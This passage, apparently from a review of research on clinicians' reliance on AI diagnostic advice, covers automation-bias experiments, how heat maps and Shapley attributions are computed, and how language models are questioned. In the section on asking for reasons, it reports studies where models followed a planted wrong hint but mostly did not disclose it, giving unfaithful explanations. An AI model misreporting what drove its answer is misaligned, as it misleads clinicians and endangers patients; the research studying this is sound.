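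Omission errors have had much less attention. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. Their gaze changed only when the prompts were wrong, which fits the idea that advice changes where readers look. The study was small, and the researchers chose a test set with many AI errors. If the drop is close to that size in practice, a missing mark, which gives the reader nothing to question, is at least as dangerous as a false one.

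In most of these studies, more experienced clinicians resist wrong advice better, but they also resist right advice more. In Küper and colleagues' study, dermatologists with more years of practice deferred to the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Those who trusted the AI more accepted more of its advice, both right and wrong. Experienced clinicians' resistance to both kinds of advice may explain why years of experience did not predict which radiologists benefited from AI in Yu and colleagues' analysis.

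### Wrong advice in fluent prose

Advice from a language model comes with reasons, and a clinician may assume the advice is sound because it is well written. Qazi and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

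Each physician had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians in each group used the recommendations. Three physicians who did not know which version each participant had received then graded the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next tests.

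The physicians who received unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received the flawed set scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference in the preprint was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with the unchanged recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set.

Those averages understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations in the flawed set were sound. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, it was about 28 points per case. Sánchez points out that every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped. Wrong recommendations still misled these physicians after 20 hours of training.

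A second experiment suggests that clinicians may sense that a recommendation is wrong and still accept it. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recruited 59 nurses and nine physicians through a paid online panel. Each participant read 21 short cases with a diagnosis and recommendation written by GPT-4, accepted or rejected the recommendation, and rated how much they trusted it. Eleven of the 21 recommendations were deliberately wrong.

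On average, participants rated wrong recommendations 0.77 points lower than right ones on a seven-point trust scale, but they still accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%). Catching an error requires both rejecting the wrong recommendation and giving the right answer, so the catch rate was at most 50%. Participants also rejected 112 of 680 right recommendations (16%), or 13% excluding cases where they ran out of time.

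Lower trust led to rejection far less often than it should have. A nurse who doubts a diagnosis but has no better one in mind may see accepting it as the safer choice. Choudhury and colleagues caution that averages cannot show whether the people who accepted a wrong recommendation were the ones who doubted it. Nobody checked the participants' licences, and most nurses do not make diagnoses of this kind alone.

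### When outcomes contradict the model

Clinicians might be expected to learn a model's weaknesses by seeing how their patients do. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with 105 physicians in one experiment and 118 in another. (The total, 223, happens to equal the number of dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study.)

The physicians imagined treating a rare disease with a drug still under development. They saw 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as not very sensitive. For each patient, the physicians decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked no better in one group than in the other.

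In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so its true effectiveness was 50 on a scale of 0 to 100. The physicians gave it to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and to 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. In a real clinic, treating the second group less often would have deprived many patients of a drug that worked.

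In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took the drug, so it was useless. Physicians gave it to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the right answer was zero for both.

The physicians' own choices made it harder for them to notice that the drug did not work. In the second experiment, the average physician treated 23 or 24 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive and would have seen about 16 of them recover. She left only six or seven untreated, too few to make it obvious that patients did just as well without the drug. In the other group, she treated about 11 and would have seen about eight recover. If she judged the drug by the number of recoveries that followed it, the labels would have seemed correct. Physicians who gave the drug more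 often also rated it as more effective.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels was partly reasonable. The disease was invented, the physicians knew nothing else about the patients, and they probably assumed that somebody had tested the AI. That would justify trusting the labels for the first few patients, but it does not explain why the physicians still believed them after 60. Wrong advice is harder to detect on a real ward than in this experiment, because outcomes there come late and have many causes.

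Even correcting people directly may not stop them from following wrong advice. Choudhury and colleagues showed their participants after every case whether the recommendation had been right, and gave or took away ten points accordingly. The first four recommendations were right. The fifth was wrong, and 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted it. They accepted 51% of the later wrong recommendations, even though they had by then seen the AI fail repeatedly. The later cases may have been harder, so the feedback may still have had some effect, but there is no sign that it made participants more selective.

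### Would a colleague's mistake do the same damage?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the errors attributed to automation bias in these experiments are the ordinary effect of wrong information. A doctor who receives a wrong laboratory result will also tend to reach a wrong diagnosis, but nobody would attribute her error to a bias in favour of laboratories.

Qazi and colleagues' trial cannot show whether wrong advice is worse than no advice, because its control group received right advice. If physicians working without a language model would have scored 85% on the same cases, the flawed recommendations account for the whole difference between the groups. If they would have scored 73%, the flawed recommendations did no net harm, and the whole difference comes from the help that the other group received. Dratsch and colleagues and Gaube and colleagues also compared wrong advice with right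 advice, so the same doubt applies to their results.

Other experiments do include an unaided comparison, and they show that wrong advice can make clinicians perform worse than they would with no advice. The dermatologists lost seven points on the images the AI got wrong, the inexperienced readers saw aneurysms they would not have suspected on their own, and the breast-screening readers missed cancers they could find without help. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 111 medical students, found that misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate. Correct explanations brought no significant improvement over having none.

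The best test of whether doctors follow wrong advice because it comes from an AI is the part of Gaube and colleagues' experiment that compared sources. Human experts wrote all of the advice, but half of the doctors believed it came from an AI and the other half believed it came from an experienced radiologist. The label made no significant difference to their accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, yet it influenced their diagnoses just as much.

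Vinas and colleagues also found weak evidence for this conclusion. Before testing physicians, they ran their drug experiment with anonymous internet users, without presenting the labels as the work of an AI, and those participants made the same mistakes the physicians later made. The comparison is loose because the two groups differed in more than how the labels were presented.

On this evidence, the objection is largely right about the cause. Doctors follow wrong advice because it is advice, and there is little sign that they follow it more readily from a machine. But the evidence is narrow. Gaube and colleagues used eight cases and could have missed a small difference between the labels. They also published in 2021, before doctors had any experience with current language models. A doctor who has since had hundreds of good answers from such a model may trust it more than she would trust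 a doctor she doesn't know.

Teaching doctors to be sceptical of AI may not be enough, because the radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' study were already sceptical and still followed wrong advice. In practice, AI advice differs from a colleague's in its timing. Gaube and colleagues note that doctors usually ask a colleague for advice after they have looked at the case themselves, whereas software can show its answer before they have formed a view. Hospitals can change that order, and a later section describes what happened when researchers did so or added warnings. Many developers have instead tried showing the doctor why the model gave its answer.

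## Explanations added to an opaque model

If the emergency doctor could see which part of the X-ray raised the pneumonia score, she could compare it with her own reading and reject the model's answer if they did not match. For images, developers usually supply a heat map. For measurements such as age, pulse and blood results, they often list how much each one contributed. Both are post hoc explanations, so the model's answer would be the same without them.

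### How software computes a heat map

The simplest heat map measures sensitivity. For each pixel, the software calculates the gradient, which is how fast the pneumonia score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The map colours the pixels with the largest gradients, but these don't necessarily contribute most to the score. Once there is enough haze to produce a high score, a little more may hardly change it, so the gradient can be small even in the area that produced the score.

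Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, works at a coarser level. An image-reading network turns the film into a stack of small grids, each with high values wherever the network has detected one particular pattern, such as an edge or a texture. DenseNet-121, a network that many chest X-ray models use, typically ends with 1,024 grids of 7 by 7 squares. The software gives each grid a weight, w, by averaging the gradient of the score over the grid's 49 squares. It then multiplies each grid's values, A, by its weight, adds the results and sets negative totals to zero:

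heat at a square = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …)

Suppose there were only two grids, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. If their values at the base of the left lung are 4 and 5, the heat there is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 1. The software then stretches the 49 squares to the size of the film and colours them.

On a film 35 centimetres wide and 43 high, each square covers about 5 by 6 centimetres. The smooth outlines on the screen come from the stretching, not from the model. The map shows the doctor roughly where the evidence for pneumonia lay, but not what the model found there. It also doesn't show her what counted against pneumonia, because the software has set those areas to zero. It explains only the pneumonia score, so if the model has missed a tumour, the map gives her no reason to look for one.

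### How software computes a Shapley attribution

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among players who had contributed unequally. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to AI models. The players are the patient's features, and the winnings are the difference between this patient's score and the average score. The software adds the features one at a time, notes how much each changes the score, and averages over every order in which it could have added them. For feature i out of n:

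φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of features in S. The value v(S) is the model's average score when the features in S have this patient's values and the rest take values from a reference group of patients.

Take a model with two inputs, fast breathing and whether the hospital used a portable X-ray machine.

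| Features set to this patient's values | Model's average score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 |
| Fast breathing | 0.40 |
| Portable machine | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.80 |

Fast breathing adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. The portable machine adds 0.30 or 0.40, so its value is 0.35. The two values add up to 0.60, the difference between 0.20 and 0.80. With 20 features, there are more than a million sets of them, so for most models the software estimates the values from a sample of those sets.

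The result depends on the reference group. Suppose the hospital replaced it with intensive care patients who had similar breathing rates but had all been X-rayed on portable machines. The software would then start from an average score of 0.50, give fast breathing 0.30, and give the portable machine zero. The list would no longer show evidence of a shortcut, even though the model and the patient had not changed.

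Even with a sensible reference group, a Shapley value describes the model, not the disease. The doctor learns that the machine raised the score by 0.35, but she has to know for herself that a machine cannot cause pneumonia.

### Errors that explanations have exposed

Developers have found faults in models this way. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large set of hospital records. A closer look at how it worked showed that a priest's visit strongly predicted imminent death. The prediction may well have been accurate, but it would have failed as soon as the pattern of visits changed. Heat maps also helped researchers find the shortcuts in the COVID-19 models that did badly on X-rays from other hospitals. Some of the highlighted areas were outside the lungs, on the letters that mark left and right.

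*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) examined models that take both images and text. The researchers ranked the visual concepts that influenced how these models classified skin lesions as malignant or benign. The ranking suggested that blue and purple markings on the skin affected the classifications. The researchers confirmed this by adding blue and purple dots to generated pictures of plain skin.

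In that study, the explanation led the researchers to suspect a problem, which they confirmed with an experiment. They could also look across many images, whereas a doctor sees one explanation for one patient and has to decide within minutes whether an odd highlight matters.

### Why a map can look right when the answer is wrong

Some saliency maps do not reflect what the model has learned. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the trained values inside image networks with random numbers, layer by layer. This should greatly change any map that depends on what the network learned. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but guided backpropagation, a popular method that gives crisp pictures, still produced nearly the same maps. It was largely tracing the edges in the image, so a neat outline of the lungs could have come from a network that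 had learned nothing about lungs.

Arun and colleagues (2021) tested eight methods on chest X-ray models, checking, among other things, whether the maps located the disease and whether retraining the same model produced similar maps. Every method failed at least one test. Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared seven methods with radiologists who marked ten findings by hand. Grad-CAM generally did best but located disease less well than the radiologists, especially when the finding was small or had a complex shape. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a 2026 review, notes that gradient-based maps are often noisy and can change substantially when the image changes slightly, while Grad-CAM may highlight broad regions and miss the precise structure.

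A faithful map can also mislead. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, pointed out that the hottest part of a map for pneumonia contains both useful and useless information. The clinician has to guess which information the model used, and she will tend to assume it was what she would have used. They concluded that explanations may help developers examine a model but cannot justify trust in an individual decision, and that hospitals should rely on thorough testing instead.

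If fluid from heart failure raised the model's pneumonia score for the emergency doctor's patient, an accurate heat map would highlight the haze at the bases of his lungs, where a doctor would expect to see pneumonia. The map would be medically plausible even though the diagnosis was wrong.

An odd map often accompanies a right answer. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and its map looks odd in half of the wrong cases and a fifth of the right ones. Out of 1,000 films, 50 wrong answers and 180 right ones would come with odd maps. A doctor who rejected every answer with an odd map would throw out more than three right answers for each wrong one.

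### Heat maps on deliberately biased models

Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested heat maps more fairly by making the models' faults as visible as they could. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part in their online vignette study. Each vignette presented a patient with acute respiratory failure, including the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest film. The clinicians then judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) each were to be a cause, and a patient could have more than one.

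Two of the nine vignettes came without AI, to measure unaided accuracy, and one came with a colleague's opinion. In the other six, an image-reading model scored each of the three diagnoses. Three of these used a reasonably accurate standard model, and the other three used models that the researchers had trained to be biased. One biased model gave a high pneumonia score to any patient aged 80 or over, another gave high heart failure scores to patients with a high body mass index, and a third predicted COPD whenever the image was blurred.

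About half of the clinicians (226) also saw a heat map with each prediction. The maps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The Hospitalist reports that the team had made these faulty explanations obvious.

| What the clinicians saw | Change from unaided accuracy (73.0%) |
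|---|---|
| Standard model, no heat map | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no heat map | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points of accuracy that clinicians had lost, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have done nothing or helped a good deal. But even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about four points less accurate than with no AI. MDedge reports that most of the loss was in specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed diseases the patients did not have. One would expect this error from people who accept a high score.

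There is still a reason to include the maps, but it is weak. On these estimates, a model without maps would do more harm than good once about 20% of its predictions were biased (2.9 out of 14.2), while a model with maps would do so only at about 33% (4.4 out of 13.5). The differences between the groups are too uncertain to put much weight on this, and nobody would knowingly install a model that was biased in a fifth of cases.

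Such plain warnings may have failed because nearly 67% of the participants, according to Healthcare Dive, had not known that AI models could be systematically biased. A clinician who has never heard of shortcuts may assume that a highlight on the ribs marks a real finding she missed. In one example from the University of Michigan, the map highlighted bone outside the lungs and some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway. Jabbour said that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. The participants were younger than average and took part through a web survey, so clinicians with more training in reading such maps might do better.

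A more specialised group did no better with heat maps, though the question was different. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and SmoothGrad maps, which average many gradient maps to reduce noise. Most of the improvement came from the prediction, and the further gain from the maps was not statistically significant.

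### Fluent reasons for a wrong answer

A heat map takes some skill to read, and a written explanation seems to avoid that problem. Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023), in *Deciphering Diagnoses*, found that three experienced doctors agreed with a given diagnosis more often after a language model explained how it fitted the patient's complaints. That is an improvement only if the diagnoses are right. The explanations themselves contained errors at rates of 5% to 30%.

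*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) separated the two situations. *Nature Medicine* published the final version on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. In the first experiment, 623 lay people tried to tell melanoma from harmless moles. Each judged 12 photographs with and without an image-reading model that was right on ten and wrong on two.

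Some participants saw only the model's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a Grad-CAM map, a set of similar photographs with the predicted diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images. GPT-4V was given the other model's prediction and told to justify it, so its text could not be a record of how that model had reached the prediction. When the other model misclassified a harmless mole as melanoma, GPT-4V described the mole as asymmetrical.

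| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy when the model was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With Grad-CAM map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| With written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Each kind of explanation increased the gain and the loss by roughly the same proportion. A model helps people more than it hurts them only if its accuracy exceeds the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, which is between 61% and 63% in all four rows. The explanations made people follow the model more without making them any better at choosing when to follow it. Written explanations raised overall accuracy the most only because this model was right five times out of six.

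The second experiment involved 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years in practice. They saw 12 photographs of skin diseases and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. A different model, built on DenseNet-121, was right on about 79% of the images they saw. Its wrong predictions had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with them. Xu's explanation is that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against her training, "so a bad explanation gets caught" (Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*).

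Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could turn few right answers into wrong ones. A physician whose accuracy stayed at that level when the model was wrong was mostly replacing the model's wrong answer with a wrong answer of her own, and her catch rate would have been low. Steady accuracy therefore does not show that the physicians caught many of the model's errors.

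They also left much of the model's correct advice unused. With AI, their first diagnosis was right 33% of the time, so they ranked something else first in more than half of the cases where the model was right. Their three diagnoses included the right one about 60% of the time, up from 16%, so many of them apparently listed the model's suggestion without believing it enough to rank it first.

Xu and colleagues gave the same task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. This supports the idea that experience protects people from relying on AI too much. But the measure behind part of this comparison is weak. It counts a participant as deferential if she gave no right answers on the images the model got wrong, and each physician saw only two or three of those. If those images were no harder than the rest, about 74% of physicians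 who ignored the AI would have met that definition by chance (0.885 to the power of 2.5). The measure also makes people with low unaided accuracy look deferential, which partly explains the finding that deferential physicians did worse on their own.

Physicians gained least from the written explanations (17.7 points, against 25.8 from the prediction alone), though the difference was not statistically significant. The explanations may still have helped, because the confidence of physicians who saw them correlated more strongly with their accuracy (0.49, against 0.08 without AI), even when the model was wrong.

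Confidence rose instead among the novice students in a 2026 trial by Teng and colleagues. The figures come from *Study*, a news report on the trial (Solan, 2026). The students, who had not yet begun their main hospital placements, answered 25 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. They got 21% right with no explanation, 23% with a correct one and 9% with a misleading one. Either kind of explanation raised their average confidence from 1.4 to 1.9 on a three-point scale. Students who read misleading explanations were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

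The misleading explanations often started from accurate premises and drew a false conclusion. Of the wrong answers that followed, 70% were the option the explanation had promoted, compared with 25% in the control group. As a share of all answers, that is about 64% in the misleading group and 20% in the control group. Oddly, correct explanations of the same format and similar length had little effect. Perhaps they pointed to their answer less clearly. Until this is clear, the trial is better evidence that wrong explanations can mislead beginners than that correct ones cannot help them. The questions were also very hard for these students, who without help did little better than guessing.

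### Explanations that are quick to check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argued that so many explanations disappoint because an explanation helps a person outperform the AI only if it lets her verify the answer, and most do not. Checking also has to be worth the effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested this idea with lay people solving mazes with an AI's help. In a difficult maze, checking whether a highlighted path runs into a wall is much quicker than solving the maze, and there the explanation reduced reliance on wrong answers. In an easy maze it made little difference, because people could solve the maze themselves almost as quickly as they could check the path.

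For a doctor, the comparison is between the time needed to check the model's answer using the explanation and the time needed to reach a diagnosis unaided. Jabbour's heat maps fit the proposal, because a highlight on the ribs may give the doctor reason to distrust the model's score, but the doctor still has to diagnose the patient from scratch.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure for patient cases shown on a screen. Seeing doses suggested by an AI shifted the doctors' prescriptions, but adding a list of the features that had most influenced the AI's suggestions did not shift them further. Such a list may include blood pressure and urine output, which matter for any dose, so a doctor cannot use it to tell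 whether the suggested dose is too high.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, recorded where doctors looked. Nineteen intensive care physicians wore eye-tracking glasses in a simulation room with a mannequin, a monitor and a paper chart. After they chose their doses, a screen showed a recommendation invented for the experiment, either safe or unsafe, with four explanations beside it. One listed important features, one gave similar cases from the training data, and the other two compared the expected results of different doses.

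The physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations against 704 when it was safe. Nearly all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation received about 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that was not significant in such a small group. The physicians noticed that something was wrong, but there is no clear sign that they used the explanations to find out what it was.

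The participants nevertheless rated the explanations as useful, at 3.2 out of 4, and their ratings did not match how much they had looked at the explanations. This is a problem for research that relies on what users report. In the largest of the more reliable experiments that the 2026 review of medical imaging describes in detail, 118 people who were not clinicians preferred explanations that altered the image to produce a different answer. The study measured their understanding, trust and satisfaction, but not how often they caught the model's errors.

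Dermatology has produced the best evidence in favour of checkable explanations. The model in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) looks for characteristics that dermatologists use and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. It names each characteristic and outlines where it found it, so a dermatologist can check whether it is there. Compared with the prediction alone, these explanations raised the trust and confidence of 116 clinicians but not their accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) found that the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with the prediction alone to 82.7% with explanations. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The average gain could come from catching more of the model's errors or from accepting more of its right answers.

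*Care to Explain?* (Prinster et al., 2024) reported results separately for correct and incorrect AI advice, and they are harder to reconcile with the proposal. In the study, 220 physicians saw chest X-rays with AI advice and one of two types of explanation. One marked the suspicious region on the patient's own film, and the other showed a typical past case. A marked region is quicker to check because the doctor only has to look at it. When the advice was right, physicians were 92.8% accurate with the marked region and 85.3% with the past case. When it was wrong, they were 23.6% and 26.1% accurate. The quicker explanation halved the rate at which physicians wrongly overrode correct advice, from about 15% to 7%, but did not help them catch more of the AI's errors.

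A hospital with a good model would still prefer the marked region, because the model's advice is right much more often than it is wrong. But ease of checking was evidently not enough to expose errors. A doctor who looks at a marked region can confirm that it contains a shadow, but she cannot as easily confirm that the shadow is pneumonia or that there is nothing important elsewhere on the film. Similarly, a student who checked only the accurate premises in Teng's misleading explanations would have found nothing wrong.

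The proposal must therefore also require that an explanation usually fail the quick check when the answer is wrong. It also matters who does the checking. A dermatologist can judge at a glance whether a mole's border is irregular, but a lay person may see irregularity as soon as somebody mentions it. Some results of these clinical experiments fit the proposal, but none of the experiments tested it directly by varying the time needed to check an explanation while keeping the model's errors the same.

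In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose having qualified experts test a model's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, instead of basing users' trust on post hoc explanations. Such testing would help a hospital decide whether to buy the pneumonia model, but it would not show the emergency doctor whether the label on this film is right.

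## Questioning a language model about its answer

The emergency doctor could test the label herself by questioning the model that produced it or by giving the case to another model. Lebovitz and colleagues spent ten months in 2019 observing radiologists who tested the output of tools that could not answer questions.

The lung tool circled possible nodules (small round spots that may be cancer) on chest CT scans, which are stacks of X-ray slices. When a circle did not match what radiologists had found, they zoomed in and scrolled through the neighbouring slices, because a blood vessel continues from one slice to the next while a nodule stops abruptly. They also changed the contrast to judge the spot's density and opened older scans to see whether it had grown. In one case, the tool circled three spots that a radiologist had not flagged. After checking them, he rejected one and added the other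 two to his diagnosis.

None of this told the radiologists how the tool worked. They went back to the patient's scans with a specific question and found enough detail there to answer it. Radiologists who estimated children's bone age had only one X-ray of the hand and a book of reference images. When one put a boy's bone age at eight or nine and the tool put it close to ten, she looked at the same images again and kept her answer. The breast radiologists had more images but averaged less than three minutes per case, and after years of unhelpful marks, they dismissed most of their tool's marks.

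Only the lung radiologists regularly changed their decisions. Nobody knows whether the new decisions were better, because Lebovitz and colleagues had no long-term results for the patients.

A language model is easier to question because it replies in words. Suppose the emergency doctor types in the man's age, symptoms and examination findings, attaches the film, and gets the answer "pneumonia". She could ask for the model's reasons, remove a finding, ask for evidence, tell it her own view, or ask again from scratch.

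### Asking for reasons

The reply would expose an error if it cited a fever that nobody had recorded, or if it never mentioned the swollen ankles. Reasons that fit the patient are harder to interpret, because the model may not have reached its answer that way.

Researchers can test for this by adding something to the prompt that sways the model's answer, then checking whether its explanation mentions the addition. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. The models got between 86% and 92% right. When the researchers added a line naming a wrong option as the correct one, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. The added line must have produced most of those answers, yet GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned it in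 their explanations. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases. The paper also describes MedOmni-45°, a 2025 benchmark with seven kinds of hint, on which no model combined good performance with resisting misleading hints and disclosing their influence.

Their other test gives weaker evidence that the models' stated reasoning was unfaithful. They asked each model for its reasoning, blanked out each part of the question that the reasoning relied on, one at a time, and ran the model again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. But if swollen ankles, an enlarged heart and fluid in both lungs all point to heart failure, a model that used all three could lose any one and still give the same answer. Removals also turned wrong answers right at a higher rate than they turned right answers wrong, which the researchers took as a further sign of unfaithful reasoning. But the models had few wrong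 answers to correct, so overall accuracy still fell by one to five points.

A model's reasons can be useful to a doctor even if they are not faithful. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), researchers scored the diagnoses and written reasoning of ten models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 3,033 answers. The two scores had a correlation of 0.85. The researchers concluded that this rules out superficial pattern-matching, but they had scored the reasoning by how closely it matched an expert panel's, and a close match does not show that the reasoning produced the diagnosis. The correlation does suggest that poor reasons are a sign of a poor diagnosis. However, the emergency doctor has no panel's answer to compare them with, so she would have to recognise poor reasons unaided, which is hardest for her in the cases where she most needs help.

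### Removing a finding

If a clinician asks a model what it would have answered had the patient not had swollen ankles, it will write a plausible reply. She learns more by opening a new conversation, entering the case without that finding and comparing the two answers. If the new reasons still mention swollen ankles, the model is not working from the case she entered.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on 14 models in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*. They changed one detail in an examination question, such as the patient's age or sex, the severity of the illness, or whether a finding was present. When they replaced "acute mountain sickness" with "chronic mountain sickness" in one question, Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute illness and chose the same drug. In 72.9% of such edits across the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, neither the reasoning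 nor the answer reflected the change.

The unchanged answers were mostly acceptable, so 72.9% is not the share of answers that were wrong. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. The fault was in reasoning that did not mention the edit. Even that is not always a fault, since a doctor explaining her choice of drug might not mention the patient's age either. The 11 models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The study also included GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but the researchers could see only their answers.

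The comparison is more informative when the removed or added fact should change the diagnosis. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes MamaBench, a single-specialty test that uses such pairs of cases. The emergency doctor could make her own pair by entering the case once as it is and once with a fever of 39.5°C, a cough that brings up phlegm, and normal ankles. If the model answers "pneumonia" both times, it is probably giving too little weight to the findings that separate pneumonia from heart failure. If the answer changes, the model responds to those findings, though it may still weigh them badly.

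### Asking for evidence

Clinicians can expose an invented reference in seconds by asking the model for its sources. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) divides the remaining work into checking whether the model has interpreted its sources correctly and whether its conclusion follows for this patient. A genuine guideline on antibiotics for pneumonia would pass the check for invented references but would not help a man with heart failure.

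Ashoo reports results from two 2026 studies. In one, evidence supported between 60% and 65% of the medical assessments made by GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5. In the other, junior clinicians in simulated encounters detected 15.8% of the false statements in text from GPT-4o, and they did no better when the stakes were higher. Their catch rate was therefore at most 15.8%, though more experienced clinicians might do better.

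Some language models can search the literature, run clinical calculators and mark regions of an image while working on an answer, and some show the user each step. In one case, a woman with poorly controlled asthma had a racing heart. Without tools, OpenAI's o3 recommended adenosine, the usual first drug. With tools, it recommended verapamil instead, after finding a guideline that warns against adenosine in asthma, which a doctor could confirm in a minute.

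The case comes from *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, June 2026). A year before its release, the researchers gave 315 cases with images from examinations, textbooks and similar sources to o3 with tools, o3 without tools and GPT-4o. Three physicians, who didn't know which model had written which answer, ranked the three answers to each case by how willing they would be to adopt them. They preferred the reasoning of o3 with tools in 84.1% of cases, most often because it cited literature or guidelines.

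With tools, the model was right in only 34.9% of cases. When it was wrong, physicians still ranked its answer first 23.9% of the time (49 cases), which Yan and colleagues count as over-reliance. The figure for o3 without tools was 27.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But when the model was right, physicians failed to rank its answer first in about 5% of cases with tools and 53% without. Visible sources apparently helped physicians recognise right answers more than reject wrong ones, as marked regions on chest X-rays did in the experiment by Prinster and colleagues.

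The 23.9% does not show how often physicians would have acted on a wrong answer, because physicians had to rank one answer first even when all three were wrong. A right answer was also easier to rank first when the other two were wrong. Yan and colleagues chose o3 because newer models, such as GPT-5, no longer show users the individual steps, so a doctor using a newer model may have less to check.

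### Telling the model what you think

The emergency doctor suspects heart failure, so she would naturally type "I think this is heart failure. Do you agree?" The reply would help her if it contained a finding she had missed or an obviously weak defence of pneumonia. If the model agrees with her, she has learned much less than it seems.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues measured how much a clinician's opinion changes a model's answer (*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, released March 2026 and since revised). They planted errors in the doctor's advice to the model, unlike Qazi and colleagues, who planted errors in the model's advice.

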